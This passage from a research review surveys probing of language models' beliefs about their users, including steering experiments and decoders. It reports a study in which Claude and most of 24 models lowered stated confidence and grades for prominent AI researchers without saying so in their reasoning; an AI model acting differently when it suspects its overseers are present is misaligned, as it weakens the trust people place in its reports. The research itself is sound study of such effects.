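But a weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. A word-counting classifier treats "harsh" and "blunt" as unrelated, so it fails on new phrasings that a classifier using word meanings could handle. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stronger baseline, a linear probe on text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that place texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers trained this baseline and a probe on the language model's hidden states on 13 topics and tested them on a fourteenth, repeating this for each topic. The hidden-state probe beat the baseline, and its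 lead was larger on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) goes further by testing probes on queries with misleading surface cues. The probes predict which capabilities a query requires, along three dimensions. On 220 such queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three dimensions right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for three text baselines, including one that used embeddings. For user attributes, a comparable set might contain retired people asking about video games and teenagers asking about pensions.

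Rephrasing a cue doesn't change what kind of cue it is. Users can reveal who they are through a direct statement, a name, a dialect or a long history of requests, and these kinds of cue differ in more than wording. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured the reading difficulty of prompts in US school grades. Prompts without a cue averaged about grade 6. Adding dialogue history raised this by about five grades, explicit statements raised it by 1.6, and African American English lowered it by 0.7. If dialect marks one group in the training data and standard English marks the other, a probe could separate the groups by how simple the text is.

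Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of cue work on another. They put explicit cues in front of ordinary tasks and trained probes on 15,000 such messages. In all three models, these probes had a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on new messages of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred better, with 0.70 to 0.72 on natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues.

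Part of the drop may come from the labels. The explicit messages were labeled with the attribute stated in the cue, while the natural conversations were labeled with the model's own most likely answer about the user. Even so, the probe's macro F1 of 0.99 on explicit cues did not predict how well it would do in ordinary chats.

### An order for the checks

The text floor is a sensible first check because it requires only the conversations, the labels and the split, with no access to the model. If the floor is within a few percentage points of the ceiling, better conversations will be more useful than a better probe. Shuffled labels should come next, since a leak between the training and test sets would spoil every later result. A control task is worth the effort mainly when the probe is nonlinear or when many conversations share topics or stock phrases.

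The next check tests the probe on held-out phrasings, with the text floor recomputed on the same split. A floor from a random split would be too high, because the text classifier has already seen the wording it is tested on. The last check uses held-out kinds of cues, which usually require new conversations, preferably with real users. A failure on this check is hard to interpret until the easier checks have ruled out simpler explanations.

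## Reading the model's own beliefs about its user

A probe can also score badly because the model is wrong about the user. Suppose that in 100 conversations, half of them with women, the model mistakes 20 of the women for men and gets everyone else right. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will match the users' true gender in only 80 of them. Training the probe on the true labels doesn't fix this, because it penalizes the probe for those 20 readings and pushes it towards anything in the hidden state that marks these users as women, whether or not the model uses it. If accuracy rises to 90% as a result, the probe predicts the users' gender better but the model's next reply less well.

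People who want to audit or correct a chatbot mostly care about its replies, which depend on what the model believes about the user. A probe reading of "male" for the man who kept getting suggestions for dresses would have been correct about him but would have hidden the belief that led to those suggestions.

### When stereotypes outweigh what users say

A model's false beliefs about its user would matter little if they were rare, or if users could correct them by saying who they are. *Reading Between the Prompts*, by Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández, tested whether users can correct them this way. In role-played conversations, the user's messages usually fit the stereotypes of their stated identity, so the three researchers built the messages from templates that let them vary the stated identity and the stereotypes separately.

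Each simulated user first introduces themselves, either with a fact such as being 16 years old or with a bare greeting. Over the next six rounds, the user asks for advice about a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. Some items are stereotypes of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men, and others are neutral, such as bread. The 14,000 conversations cover 13 groups by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The researchers ran them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and read each model with probes that were trained only on the introductions and include the "no information" class described earlier.

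When users stated their group and then kept to neutral topics, the probes on Llama still read the stated group more than 90% of the time after six rounds. On OLMo, the rate for age fell to 67%. When users did not state their group but talked about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma read "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. On Llama, the rates were 24.6% and 0%.

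The researchers then tested conversations in which stereotypes conflicted with the user's introduction. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Gemma read the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group only 23.9% to 39.3%. On Llama, the probe's readings mostly matched what users had said, but it still read the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

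These percentages call for some caution because the probes learned from sentences like "I am Asian", and might respond to a conversation that often mentions miso soup even if the model attributes nothing to the user. The probes also seem unreliable in longer conversations. With neutral topics and no stated identity, Gemma's readings for most attributes became more random as the conversation went on, and the age readings on both Gemma and Llama drifted to "child".

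The models' replies are better evidence, and they show a smaller effect. When asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even after stereotyped conversations. Requests that depended on the user's identity without asking about it revealed more. For example, after a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote one featuring Korean street food and K-pop. When the stereotypes contradicted the user's introduction, only Gemma's answers consistently shifted towards the stereotype, and only for gender, where mentions of the stereotyped group rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

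The researchers also tried to correct the false readings by steering. Adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the hidden states made that group the most likely completion in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups, it did so in every conversation. Too much steering made the model answer with only the group's name. When users had stated nothing, steering the model towards "no information" made its answers to indirect requests mention the stereotyped group even more often, possibly because the probe learned this class from bare greetings. Its direction may represent "the user has made no statement" rather than uncertainty, and a model can guess confidently about a user who has made no statement.

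### Taking the labels from the model

Probes trained on introductions still learn from what users state about themselves. Holmov and colleagues instead take the labels from the model, using a method they call Belief Self-Distillation. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Here both are copies of the same model, and neither copy's own weights change.

The labels come from multiple-choice questions. After each conversation, the researchers ask the model something like "Which best describes this user's intent?", with lettered options, and record the probability it gives to each letter. Models often favor particular letters, so the researchers use four wordings of each question and rotate the options until each one has appeared at every letter. If the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.9 as option A and 0.7 as option B, the elicited belief, written b, is the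 average, 0.8. Open questions would be harder to use because the model might refuse, hedge or give an answer outside the list.

The answers depend on how the question is asked, though averaging helps. Across the three models in the study, the top answer in a given layout matched the majority answer 72% to 78% of the time. User intent was the most consistent attribute, at 92% to 95%. Refusals averaged under 5%, with a high of 14.4% when Llama was asked to judge political orientation.

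Next, the researchers run one copy of the model, the teacher, on the conversation alone and take the hidden state h of the last token at a chosen layer. In these models h has 4,096 entries. A trained matrix A compresses it to 128 numbers:

v = A·h

The other copy, the student, receives one of the multiple-choice questions but never sees the conversation. A second trained matrix, B, turns v back into a vector of full size, and the researchers add it to the student's hidden state at the same layer:

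h′ = h_student + B·v

The student then answers the question with a distribution b̂. Training adjusts only A and B, which together have about 0.01% as many parameters as the model, to minimize the KL divergence D(b‖b̂). Without v, the student could at best give the same answer for every user, so whatever it gets right about a particular user must come through the 128 numbers. Because the researchers read the teacher's hidden state before it sees the question, the same numbers must work for questions about every attribute.

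Five of the 13 attributes are demographic, such as gender, continent and income. The other eight concern the user's manner and aims, such as trust in AI, emotional state and whether the intent is benign or adversarial. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The corpus has about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 are real chats from WildChat, a public collection. The other 31,000 are adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset, which Holmov and colleagues added because ordinary chats contain few hostile users. They describe the corpus as natural, though real chats make up less than half of it.

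### What the 128 numbers hold

To measure how much information survives compression into v, Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's most likely answer for each attribute, once from v and once from the full hidden state. For Llama, macro F1 was 0.67 from v and 0.70 from the hidden state, against 0.32 from random vectors. The drop from hidden state to v was just as small in the other two models. Although v is trained to encode the whole distribution, these scores count only the top answer. A vector that recorded beliefs of 0.55 and 0.95 identically would score just as well as one that distinguished them, so the scores don't show whether v encodes how strongly the model holds a belief.

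The labels used to train a probe strongly affect how well it works on natural conversations. As noted in the discussion of held-out cues, probes trained on explicit statements fail on such conversations. For Llama, the macro F1 falls from 0.99 to 0.43, when random guessing would give about 0.34. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the drop, because the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, also falls, from 1.00 to 0.66. Probes trained on the model's own beliefs reach an AUC of 0.92 on both explicit statements and natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues modeled the explicit-statement probes on those in *Reading Between the Prompts*, which is another reason to treat that study's probe readings with caution.

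The second test is whether changing v changes the belief. To change the belief from "male" to "female", the researchers subtract the average v for users the model takes to be male from the average for users it takes to be female. They then scale the difference to a chosen strength and add it to the model's hidden state through B. For comparison, they do the same with averages of the raw hidden states, and with random directions. The table shows how often the model's multiple-choice answers flipped, averaged over 86 pairs of values with 50 conversations each.

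| Model | Steering through v | Steering with raw hidden states | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Llama gives by far the most favorable results. In Qwen3, even a random push flips more than a quarter of the answers. Some attributes are also hard to flip. The flip rate for the user's continent is only 18% in Qwen3 and 32% in OLMo.

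The comparison with raw steering also somewhat favors B, because B was trained to change a model's answers to these same questions and the raw averages were not. Replacing B with a random matrix while keeping v made steering worse for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama (62 in Qwen3 and 71 in OLMo). This confirms that B matters, which is expected of a matrix trained on the test questions. Freely written replies would provide stronger evidence, but for these Holmov and colleagues mostly offer examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender, along with a measured effect of inferred intent on refusals.

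Flips are also a coarse measure. The researchers steered only conversations in which the model's top answer led the next by at least 0.05, so a flip may lower that answer's probability only from 0.53 to 0.47. In Llama, the mean shift in probability was 0.31, which is substantial but less dramatic than the 78% flip rate.

When the researchers steered one attribute in Llama, the answers about the other 12 flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since someone who learns that a user went to university might also revise their guess about the user's income. But an average over all pairs of attributes doesn't separate these revisions from damage. Using v to correct one belief is likely to disturb several others.

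### The default user, and a geometry that models share

The vectors v for different users are very similar. Their cosine similarity to the average vector is 0.89 to 0.92, where 1 would mean they all pointed the same way. At 0.9, the component perpendicular to the average makes up about 19% (1 − 0.9²) of a vector's squared length. Holmov and colleagues call the average the default user. In all three models, the probes decode it as a man from Europe with a middle income, no politics, a neutral mood and benign intent. They decode only the benign intent with high confidence (0.98).

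They attribute this default to the corpus rather than to a fixed prior in the models, and that seems right, because averaging over a different set of chats would produce a different default user. "The typical user in the collection" may be a better description of it than "the model's assumption when it has no information about the user".

The models also represent users' differences from that average in similar ways. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures whether conversations that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in another. It is 1 when the two arrangements match, up to rotation and scale. For the three pairs of models it is 0.73, 0.73 and 0.79, and it falls to about 0.01 when the researchers shuffle the conversations. They also fitted a rotation from one model's user vectors to another's and applied it to conversations where the two models' beliefs about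 the user differed. After the rotation, the second model's probe read the first model's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

Holmov and colleagues see this as a sign that independently trained models represent users in a common way. However, they trained all three sets of vectors on the same conversations to answer the same 13 questions, and for 8 of the 13 attributes the three models have the same most common answer. Vectors trained to give similar answers would resemble each other somewhat even if the models worked differently. Shuffling the conversations removes this source of agreement along with everything else, so the 0.01 doesn't rule it out. One way to check would be to compare the models' raw hidden states on the same conversations.

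### Beliefs that show in the replies

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research lab Transluce, define a model's beliefs about its user by its behavior, because its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user may not match how it acts. They continue the conversation with a request whose answer depends on the user attribute being measured, such as where to renew a driver's license. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges what each reply assumes about the user, and the average of its judgments is the "revealed belief".

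Choi and colleagues train a decoder to read such beliefs from hidden states. The decoder is a copy of the language model, fine-tuned to answer questions about those states. It receives the hidden states in place of ordinary words, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Each training example pairs a system prompt that reveals a fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, with a request to which the fact is relevant. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model's reply matched the fact, about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. The decoder receives hidden states from the request alone, so it can't read the fact directly from the system prompt.

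Choi and colleagues then tested the decoder on the real conversations in PRISM. For gender, the decoder on the 8B model matched the participants' own reports 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the model's answers when asked outright. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM participants' true gender, as we should expect if training on true labels makes a probe correct the model's mistakes.

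The decoder and the probe differ in more than their labels, though. The decoder reads the hidden states of the user's whole last message, while the probe reads only those of the five tokens that introduce the reply. The decoder is also a full language model, so if the hidden states preserve the words "my husband", it could infer the user's gender from them, even if the model had not. Researchers usually keep probes simple for this reason.

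Choi and colleagues partly answer this worry with interventions. They changed the hidden states step by step until the decoder's output moved to a different value, then checked whether the model's replies followed. The replies generally did when the decoder read every layer. When it read only the middle layer, its output changed but the replies moved much less, even though the two decoders were about equally accurate at reading the hidden states. In a separate test, the researchers found small groups of 8 to 26 neurons that push the model towards treating the user as French, Indian or South Korean. Turning these neurons up changed the replies, and both decoders' outputs followed, although neither had been trained on such changes.

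The revealed beliefs were hard to obtain. Llama models asked for a story about the user nearly always made the main character female, whatever the conversation had been about, whereas the default user that Holmov and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B is male. A model's default thus depends on what someone asks it to do, and there may be no single assumption behind all its replies. For PRISM, Choi and colleagues found only two requests that worked, one for a biographical infobox and one for an obituary, and these worked only for gender in the 8B model. They then dropped every conversation in which the two requests gave different answers, so the 73% applies only to conversations in which that model was consistent about the user's gender.

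For Llama-3.1-70B, Choi and colleagues had to fall back on scoring answers against the participants' true gender. The decoder scored 0.47, while asking the model scored 0.26 with an open question and 0.06 with multiple choice. They suggest that asking becomes less reliable as models improve. But better training in refusing such questions would produce the same pattern, and they mention such training when explaining why asking works fairly well on the smaller model. The decoder's 0.47 is also unimpressive in absolute terms, since always giving the same answer would score about 0.5 if men and women were equally common. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) fine-tunes a later kind of decoder on the same data and restricts it to a small set of active concepts. It reports better results than both direct prompting and an earlier decoder without that restriction.

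### Evidence from frontier models

All of these models have open weights, and most are small. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of the leading commercial models, but they can vary who the user appears to be and see how the model's behavior changes.

In *User awareness in frontier models*, a study for Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude with 280 user identities. They put each user's name, e-mail address and occupation where the coding tool Claude Code normally stores them. The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict its own conduct in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer or handle a borderline request.

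With 70 well-known figures in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These averages are small, but the effect was much larger for a few people. Confidence fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from recognizing the person. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

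The models seldom mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning referred to it in 118 of 14,066 trials. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly every case, which is a good reason to examine hidden states where possible.

Zhong and colleagues also varied how much information the model received about the user. In GLM-5.2, the drop in confidence for famous AI figures was 1.39 or 1.64 points with full details, depending on the e-mail address used, and 0.81 or 0.65 points with the address alone. The smaller drop could come from a graded belief, with the model reacting half as strongly when it is half as sure, or from a point guess, with the model recognizing about half as many of the people and reacting fully to each. Distinguishing these explanations would require the distribution of shifts for individual people, with enough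 repeated trials to tell the shifts from noise.

The researchers also supplied these identities outright, and the model had no evidence that they were false. The study shows that frontier models act on who the user is, but it doesn't show how they infer this or how often they get it wrong.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used on several of its own models, including Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry much of what the hidden state contains. Researchers don't have to choose in advance which attributes to look for, and the texts still mention users' gender and occupation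 where the context allows an inference.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. In one such conversation, the generated texts described the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the user's mention of vodka to champagne. They found the same pattern in four more conversations, with switches to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The cause appeared to be faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

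This looks like a false belief about a user that led to a useless reply. However, the generated texts can invent details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting themes that recur across neighboring tokens more than any single claim. Alternatively, a model could learn from such training data to reply in the source language when English text reads like a translation. It would then hold a belief about the text rather than the user, and the description of a Russian-speaking user might be only the closest available wording for that belief.

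## Reading what the user wants and believes

Suppose a user writes: "I retired from teaching last year and just finished my first short story. Magazines don't take anything over 1,000 words, so I cut it to 990. Here it is!" The message reveals a user attribute, that the user is a retired teacher. It also reveals a false belief, since many magazines publish longer stories. The user's aim is less clear, because they may want congratulations or notes on the draft.

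A chat model could get any one of these right and the others wrong. Like the aim, the belief can change during the conversation, since someone may correct it. *Cognitive World Model for Progressive BDI/E Trajectory Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2026), a framework for evaluating chatbots, also separates desires (what the user wants) from intentions (what the user plans or commits to doing). In those terms, the wish for congratulations is a desire, and a decision to submit the story would be an intention. User intent, as Kwon studies it, is the desire behind a single message.

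The writer's mistaken belief about magazines also differs from the beliefs elicited in the previous section. Those are the model's beliefs about its user, while a model that represents the writer's mistake has a belief about what the writer believes.

### Recognition or criticism

Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote a pair of messages about each of 60 finished objects, such as a birdhouse. The messages in each pair differ only in the opening. On held-out phrasings, a probe at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.00 at identifying what the sender wanted, while a baseline using word counts did no better than chance. Probes on five other models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Llama families, also scored 1.00.

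The 120 messages contain only 16 different openings, so they are far from 120 independent tests. A perfect score is still unlikely to be luck, but we can't tell from it how the probe would handle the many other ways people share their work. The senders also state what they want fairly directly in the openings, so a classifier using text embeddings might do as well as the probe. The result shows that the model carries the meaning of the opening to the end of the message, but not that it infers an unstated wish.

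The openings for criticism contained an instruction and those for recognition did not, so the probe might have detected instructions of any kind. Kwon rewrote the recognition openings as instructions too, such as "please just celebrate this with me". Across four models and three depths, the probes scored between 0.89 and 1.00, compared with 0.69 for word counts.

Kwon also ran the test on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The probes scored 0.99 on the base versions of both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, so assistant training doesn't create this representation. That makes sense, because people respond differently to a proud maker than to someone who asks for flaws, and a base model has to predict those responses.

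### Wishes that users leave unstated

In a second set of messages, the sender never says what they want. The birdhouse is either "a birthday present for my mom", which suggests the sender wants appreciation, or "going in my portfolio", which suggests they want scrutiny. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts. On Garg's scale, that is 63% to 86% of the headroom between word counts and a ceiling of 1. This is much better evidence that the model contributes something than the results for role-played user attributes, where the probes barely beat their text floors, if at all.

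The probes may be partly detecting tone, since messages about a birthday present tend to sound warmer than messages about a portfolio. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained probes on the warm ones and tested them on the neutral ones. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, and the probes scored 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. The probes detect something besides warmth, but in Llama much of what they learned from warm messages didn't carry over to neutral ones.

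The labels are also less certain here. Someone who asks for blunt criticism has said what they want, but when someone mentions a present for their mother, the label is Kwon's judgment of what such a person wants. A real sender might still want to know whether the roof will leak. Accuracy on these messages therefore measures agreement with Kwon's reading. *RealCompanion* (2026) raises a similar problem with simulated users, whose wants are set by their instructions.

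A third pair of intents was wanting support and wanting practical help, tested on messages in which someone describes a difficulty. The messages again don't state which the sender wants, and their wording is less informative, with word counts scoring 0.57. The probes scored between 0.71 and 0.86, so the finding isn't limited to people sharing their projects, though the signal is weaker.

Kwon also tried 23 handwritten messages that followed no template, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". A probe trained only on the template messages classified all 23 correctly. Kwon calls this a smoke test, which is fair because Kwon wrote all the messages and "wanted to tell someone" comes close to stating the wish.

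### From the representation to the reply

Although the probe detects the wish for recognition perfectly in Qwen2.5-3B, only 65% of the model's replies honor it. Kwon counted a reply as honoring the wish if it acknowledged the object without offering feedback, and used a list of typical phrases to detect such offers. The classifications matched the majority view of three human raters on 88% of 60 sampled replies.

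The sender's wish does affect the reply, though less than a perfect probe score might suggest. The three models where the problem was clearest offered feedback to 68% to 80% of senders who asked for criticism, compared with 35% to 43% of those who wanted recognition. Kwon therefore seems to overstate the problem in describing the intent in the other 35% of replies as "discarded".

To see whether the models could do better, Kwon steered them by adding a probe's weights to the hidden state during the reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, this raised the rate from 65% to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. The table shows the rates for all six models.

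| Model | Wish honored by default | Wish honored with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models show a clear gap between representing the wish and acting on it. The others mostly honor it. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Mistral-7B does better than Qwen2.5-14B, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B honors the wish only 78% of the time. Kwon had registered a geometric explanation in advance, predicting that the direction for intent would line up more closely with the direction for acknowledging rather than offering feedback in the models without a gap. The prediction failed, because Phi-3.5-mini, which honored the wish most often, had the weakest alignment.

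The 98% applies to replies of about 40 tokens, or a sentence or two. When Kwon let Qwen2.5-3B write 100 tokens, it tended to acknowledge the object first and then return to giving feedback. Feedback appeared in 17 of 24 replies steered towards recognition, up from 3 when the limit was 45 tokens.

Steering also overrode explicit requests. When Kwon applied the same vector to senders who had asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The vector may have changed what the model took the user to want, as Kwon believes, or it may only have suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the steering vector is nearly perpendicular to a direction fitted to the replies. However, Kwon concedes that this direction is noisy, and noise alone would make the two look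 less alike.

Random vectors of the same length provide another check. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, and steering it towards recognition produced feedback in 3, a difference of 14. The best of 48 random vectors reached a difference of 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16, and the best random vector reached 15. The learned direction beat all the random ones, but a large enough push in an arbitrary direction can sometimes change the replies almost as much. For support versus help, random vectors worked as well as the learned one, and Kwon reports that result as a failure.

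The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe is perfect at layer 24, but steering there leaves the rate at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raises it to 100%. Kwon takes this as a sign that the model represents the wish several layers before using it, but accepts that the same delay could occur for information the model normally acts on.

Telling the model what the sender wants works about as well as steering. An explicit instruction raised the rate to 93%, statistically indistinguishable from the 98% with steering. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, perhaps because it prompted the model to help.

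Other researchers have found similar gaps without looking inside the models. In *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for assistance that takes the user's beliefs into account, models asked directly for a solution often failed to use what they could infer about the user. They generally did better when a prompt told them to work out the user's beliefs and profile first and then use these in the solution. This instruction may have helped because it was more specific than Kwon's.

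*PASK* (2026) tested whether models notice when a user has an unstated need. GPT-5-Mini scored 66.5 and Gemini-3-Flash 83.3, while several others scored below 40. Many models were good at either helping or staying silent when the user needed nothing, but not both. Kwon's steering has the same weakness, because it reduces unwanted feedback largely by reducing all feedback.

Kwon's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kwon wrote the messages, assigned the labels and was one of the three raters. For four of the six models, Kwon also chose the steering layer using the same messages that produced the results in the table. For the other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, a second test used different objects for tuning and testing, and the improvement held up (from 70% to 100% and from 53% to 87%). The code and messages are public, so others can repeat the work, but it would be more important to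 test messages from real senders who say afterwards what they had wanted.

### Why a perfect probe cannot show degree

In Kwon's main set of messages, the sender always wants either recognition or criticism and makes the wish fairly clear. Suppose one model holds a graded belief, giving recognition a probability of 0.95 after every proud opening and 0.05 after every request for criticism, while another makes a point guess and records only "recognition" or "criticism". In both models, the hidden states fall into two separate groups that a probe can tell apart perfectly. The models would differ on messages with weak or mixed evidence, but the set contains none, so even perfect accuracy on it can't show whether a model's belief is graded.

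The probe's probability doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, 1 for every recognition message and −1 for every criticism message, and the probe's b is 0. Any positive weight w then classifies every message correctly. The training loss per message is ln(1 + e^−w), which is 0.31 for w = 1 and about 0.00005 for w = 10. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so only the penalty for large weights keeps w finite.

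Suppose an ambiguous message leaves the model at 0.2. The probe with w = 1 gives recognition a probability of 0.55, and the probe with w = 10 gives it 0.88. Both probes read the same model and classify every original message correctly. The difference comes from the researcher's choice of penalty, so neither number measures how sure the model is.

Two classes also leave no room for users who haven't decided what they want. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes an intent the user has but hasn't expressed from one the user has left open. The retired teacher may be hoping for praise without saying so, or may have no particular reply in mind. A reading of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure about a settled wish, or that it is confident the wish isn't settled. Asking what the teacher wants would help in the first case, while offering a few options might be better in the second.

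A test for degree needs evidence that builds up gradually. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) provides an example, though for the persona the model speaks as rather than the user. As the context gained more first-person statements from one of three personas, the reading for that persona in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.33 (an even split) through 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.73 to 0.95. These readings aren't strictly probabilities, since another persona's ended at −0.02, but they do show intermediate states. Kwon's stated wishes include no such intermediate cases.

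### What the user believes

Users' false beliefs matter because models often go along with them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this by adding wrong answers to questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This raised error rates in ordinary models, and raised them further in models trained to sound warm. To handle such a message well, a model needs to represent both that the answer is Paris and that the user thinks it is London. The errors don't show that a model represents the user's belief, because the word "London" alone could make that answer more likely.

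Researchers first looked for this separation with characters in stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which a barista, Noor, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They then gave the model a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They trained one probe to predict whether the statement is true in the story and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

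The design makes the second task hard to solve from wording. Noor believes the almond statement and rejects the oat statement if she saw the swap, and does the reverse if she didn't. Neither the word "almond" nor whether she saw the swap is enough to determine the answer, and a weighted sum of the two can't give the right answer in all four cases. A linear probe can succeed reliably only if the model has already combined them.

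Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head in Mistral-7B. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

Steering these heads towards "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% and true-belief accuracy fell from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which DeepSeek answered both versions correctly barely changed, from 37% to 38%, so in that model the steering mostly replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones.

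Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, using probes on the residual stream. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, probes identified whether statements were true with 95% accuracy. They were less accurate on characters' beliefs, at around 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Further training as an assistant raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B.

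The readings of characters' beliefs were also fragile. Adding ten random tokens or an irrelevant belief statement made the probes less accurate. So did clarifying that the question was about the end of the story, which should have helped. Bortoletto and colleagues report that probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, and they take this as evidence against spurious correlations. But as with user attributes, probes that pass this test could still be relying on wording, and the balanced stories guard against that better.

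Later results on such stories are mixed. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two model families through training. Success on false-belief questions appeared relatively late in pretraining and only in sufficiently large models, and assistant training improved it most in the condition that best tests reasoning about beliefs. But one model's answers about a character who always knew where an object was still depended on what another character knew. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that leading models match people on many such tests but remain sensitive to small changes in format, and that they don't always act on a person's mental state even when they predict it correctly.

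A user's beliefs may be harder to read than Noor's. The story describes what Noor saw, but the retired teacher's message doesn't explain how the mistake arose. The model has to recognize that the claim about magazines is wrong and attribute it to the teacher. A probe that works on stories may not work on user messages, and the training data for a new probe would need to separate what users believe from the words they use.

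*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (ICML 2026) divides a model's picture of its user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with subcategories. These correspond to low-dimensional subspaces of the hidden states, each described by a few directions. A single direction gives only a position along a line, but several together can distinguish kinds of belief as well as degrees of one kind. Moving the hidden states along directions in these subspaces changed the user profile that the model inferred. The intent a model infers also affects whether it refuses a request.

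The subspaces make it less likely that a model has only one general "user" direction, but they don't show that it holds graded beliefs about what users think. A position in a subspace could record how strongly the teacher believes in the word limit, how confident the model is that the teacher believes in it, or just how much the message resembles others that contain mistaken claims. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the teacher's confidence and the clarity of the evidence independently.

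## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Much of what a language model computes never appears in its reply. In one conversation, LLaMa2Chat-13B declined to guess the user's gender. Chen and colleagues converted its hidden states at each layer into a prediction of the next word, and found that the intermediate layers predicted the correct gender but the last two layers overrode it. A probe on the intermediate layers would have read the model correctly but predicted its answer poorly.

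Information can also go unused because the request doesn't call for it. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and the second records the user's gender, but the layers that produce flight advice use only the first. A probe can read the second entry perfectly, but changing that entry won't alter the advice. The same entry might matter a lot when the user asks what to wear.

### Adding and removing a direction

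To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers keep the request the same, change the hidden state and compare the replies. Steering usually means adding a vector:

h′ = h + N·v

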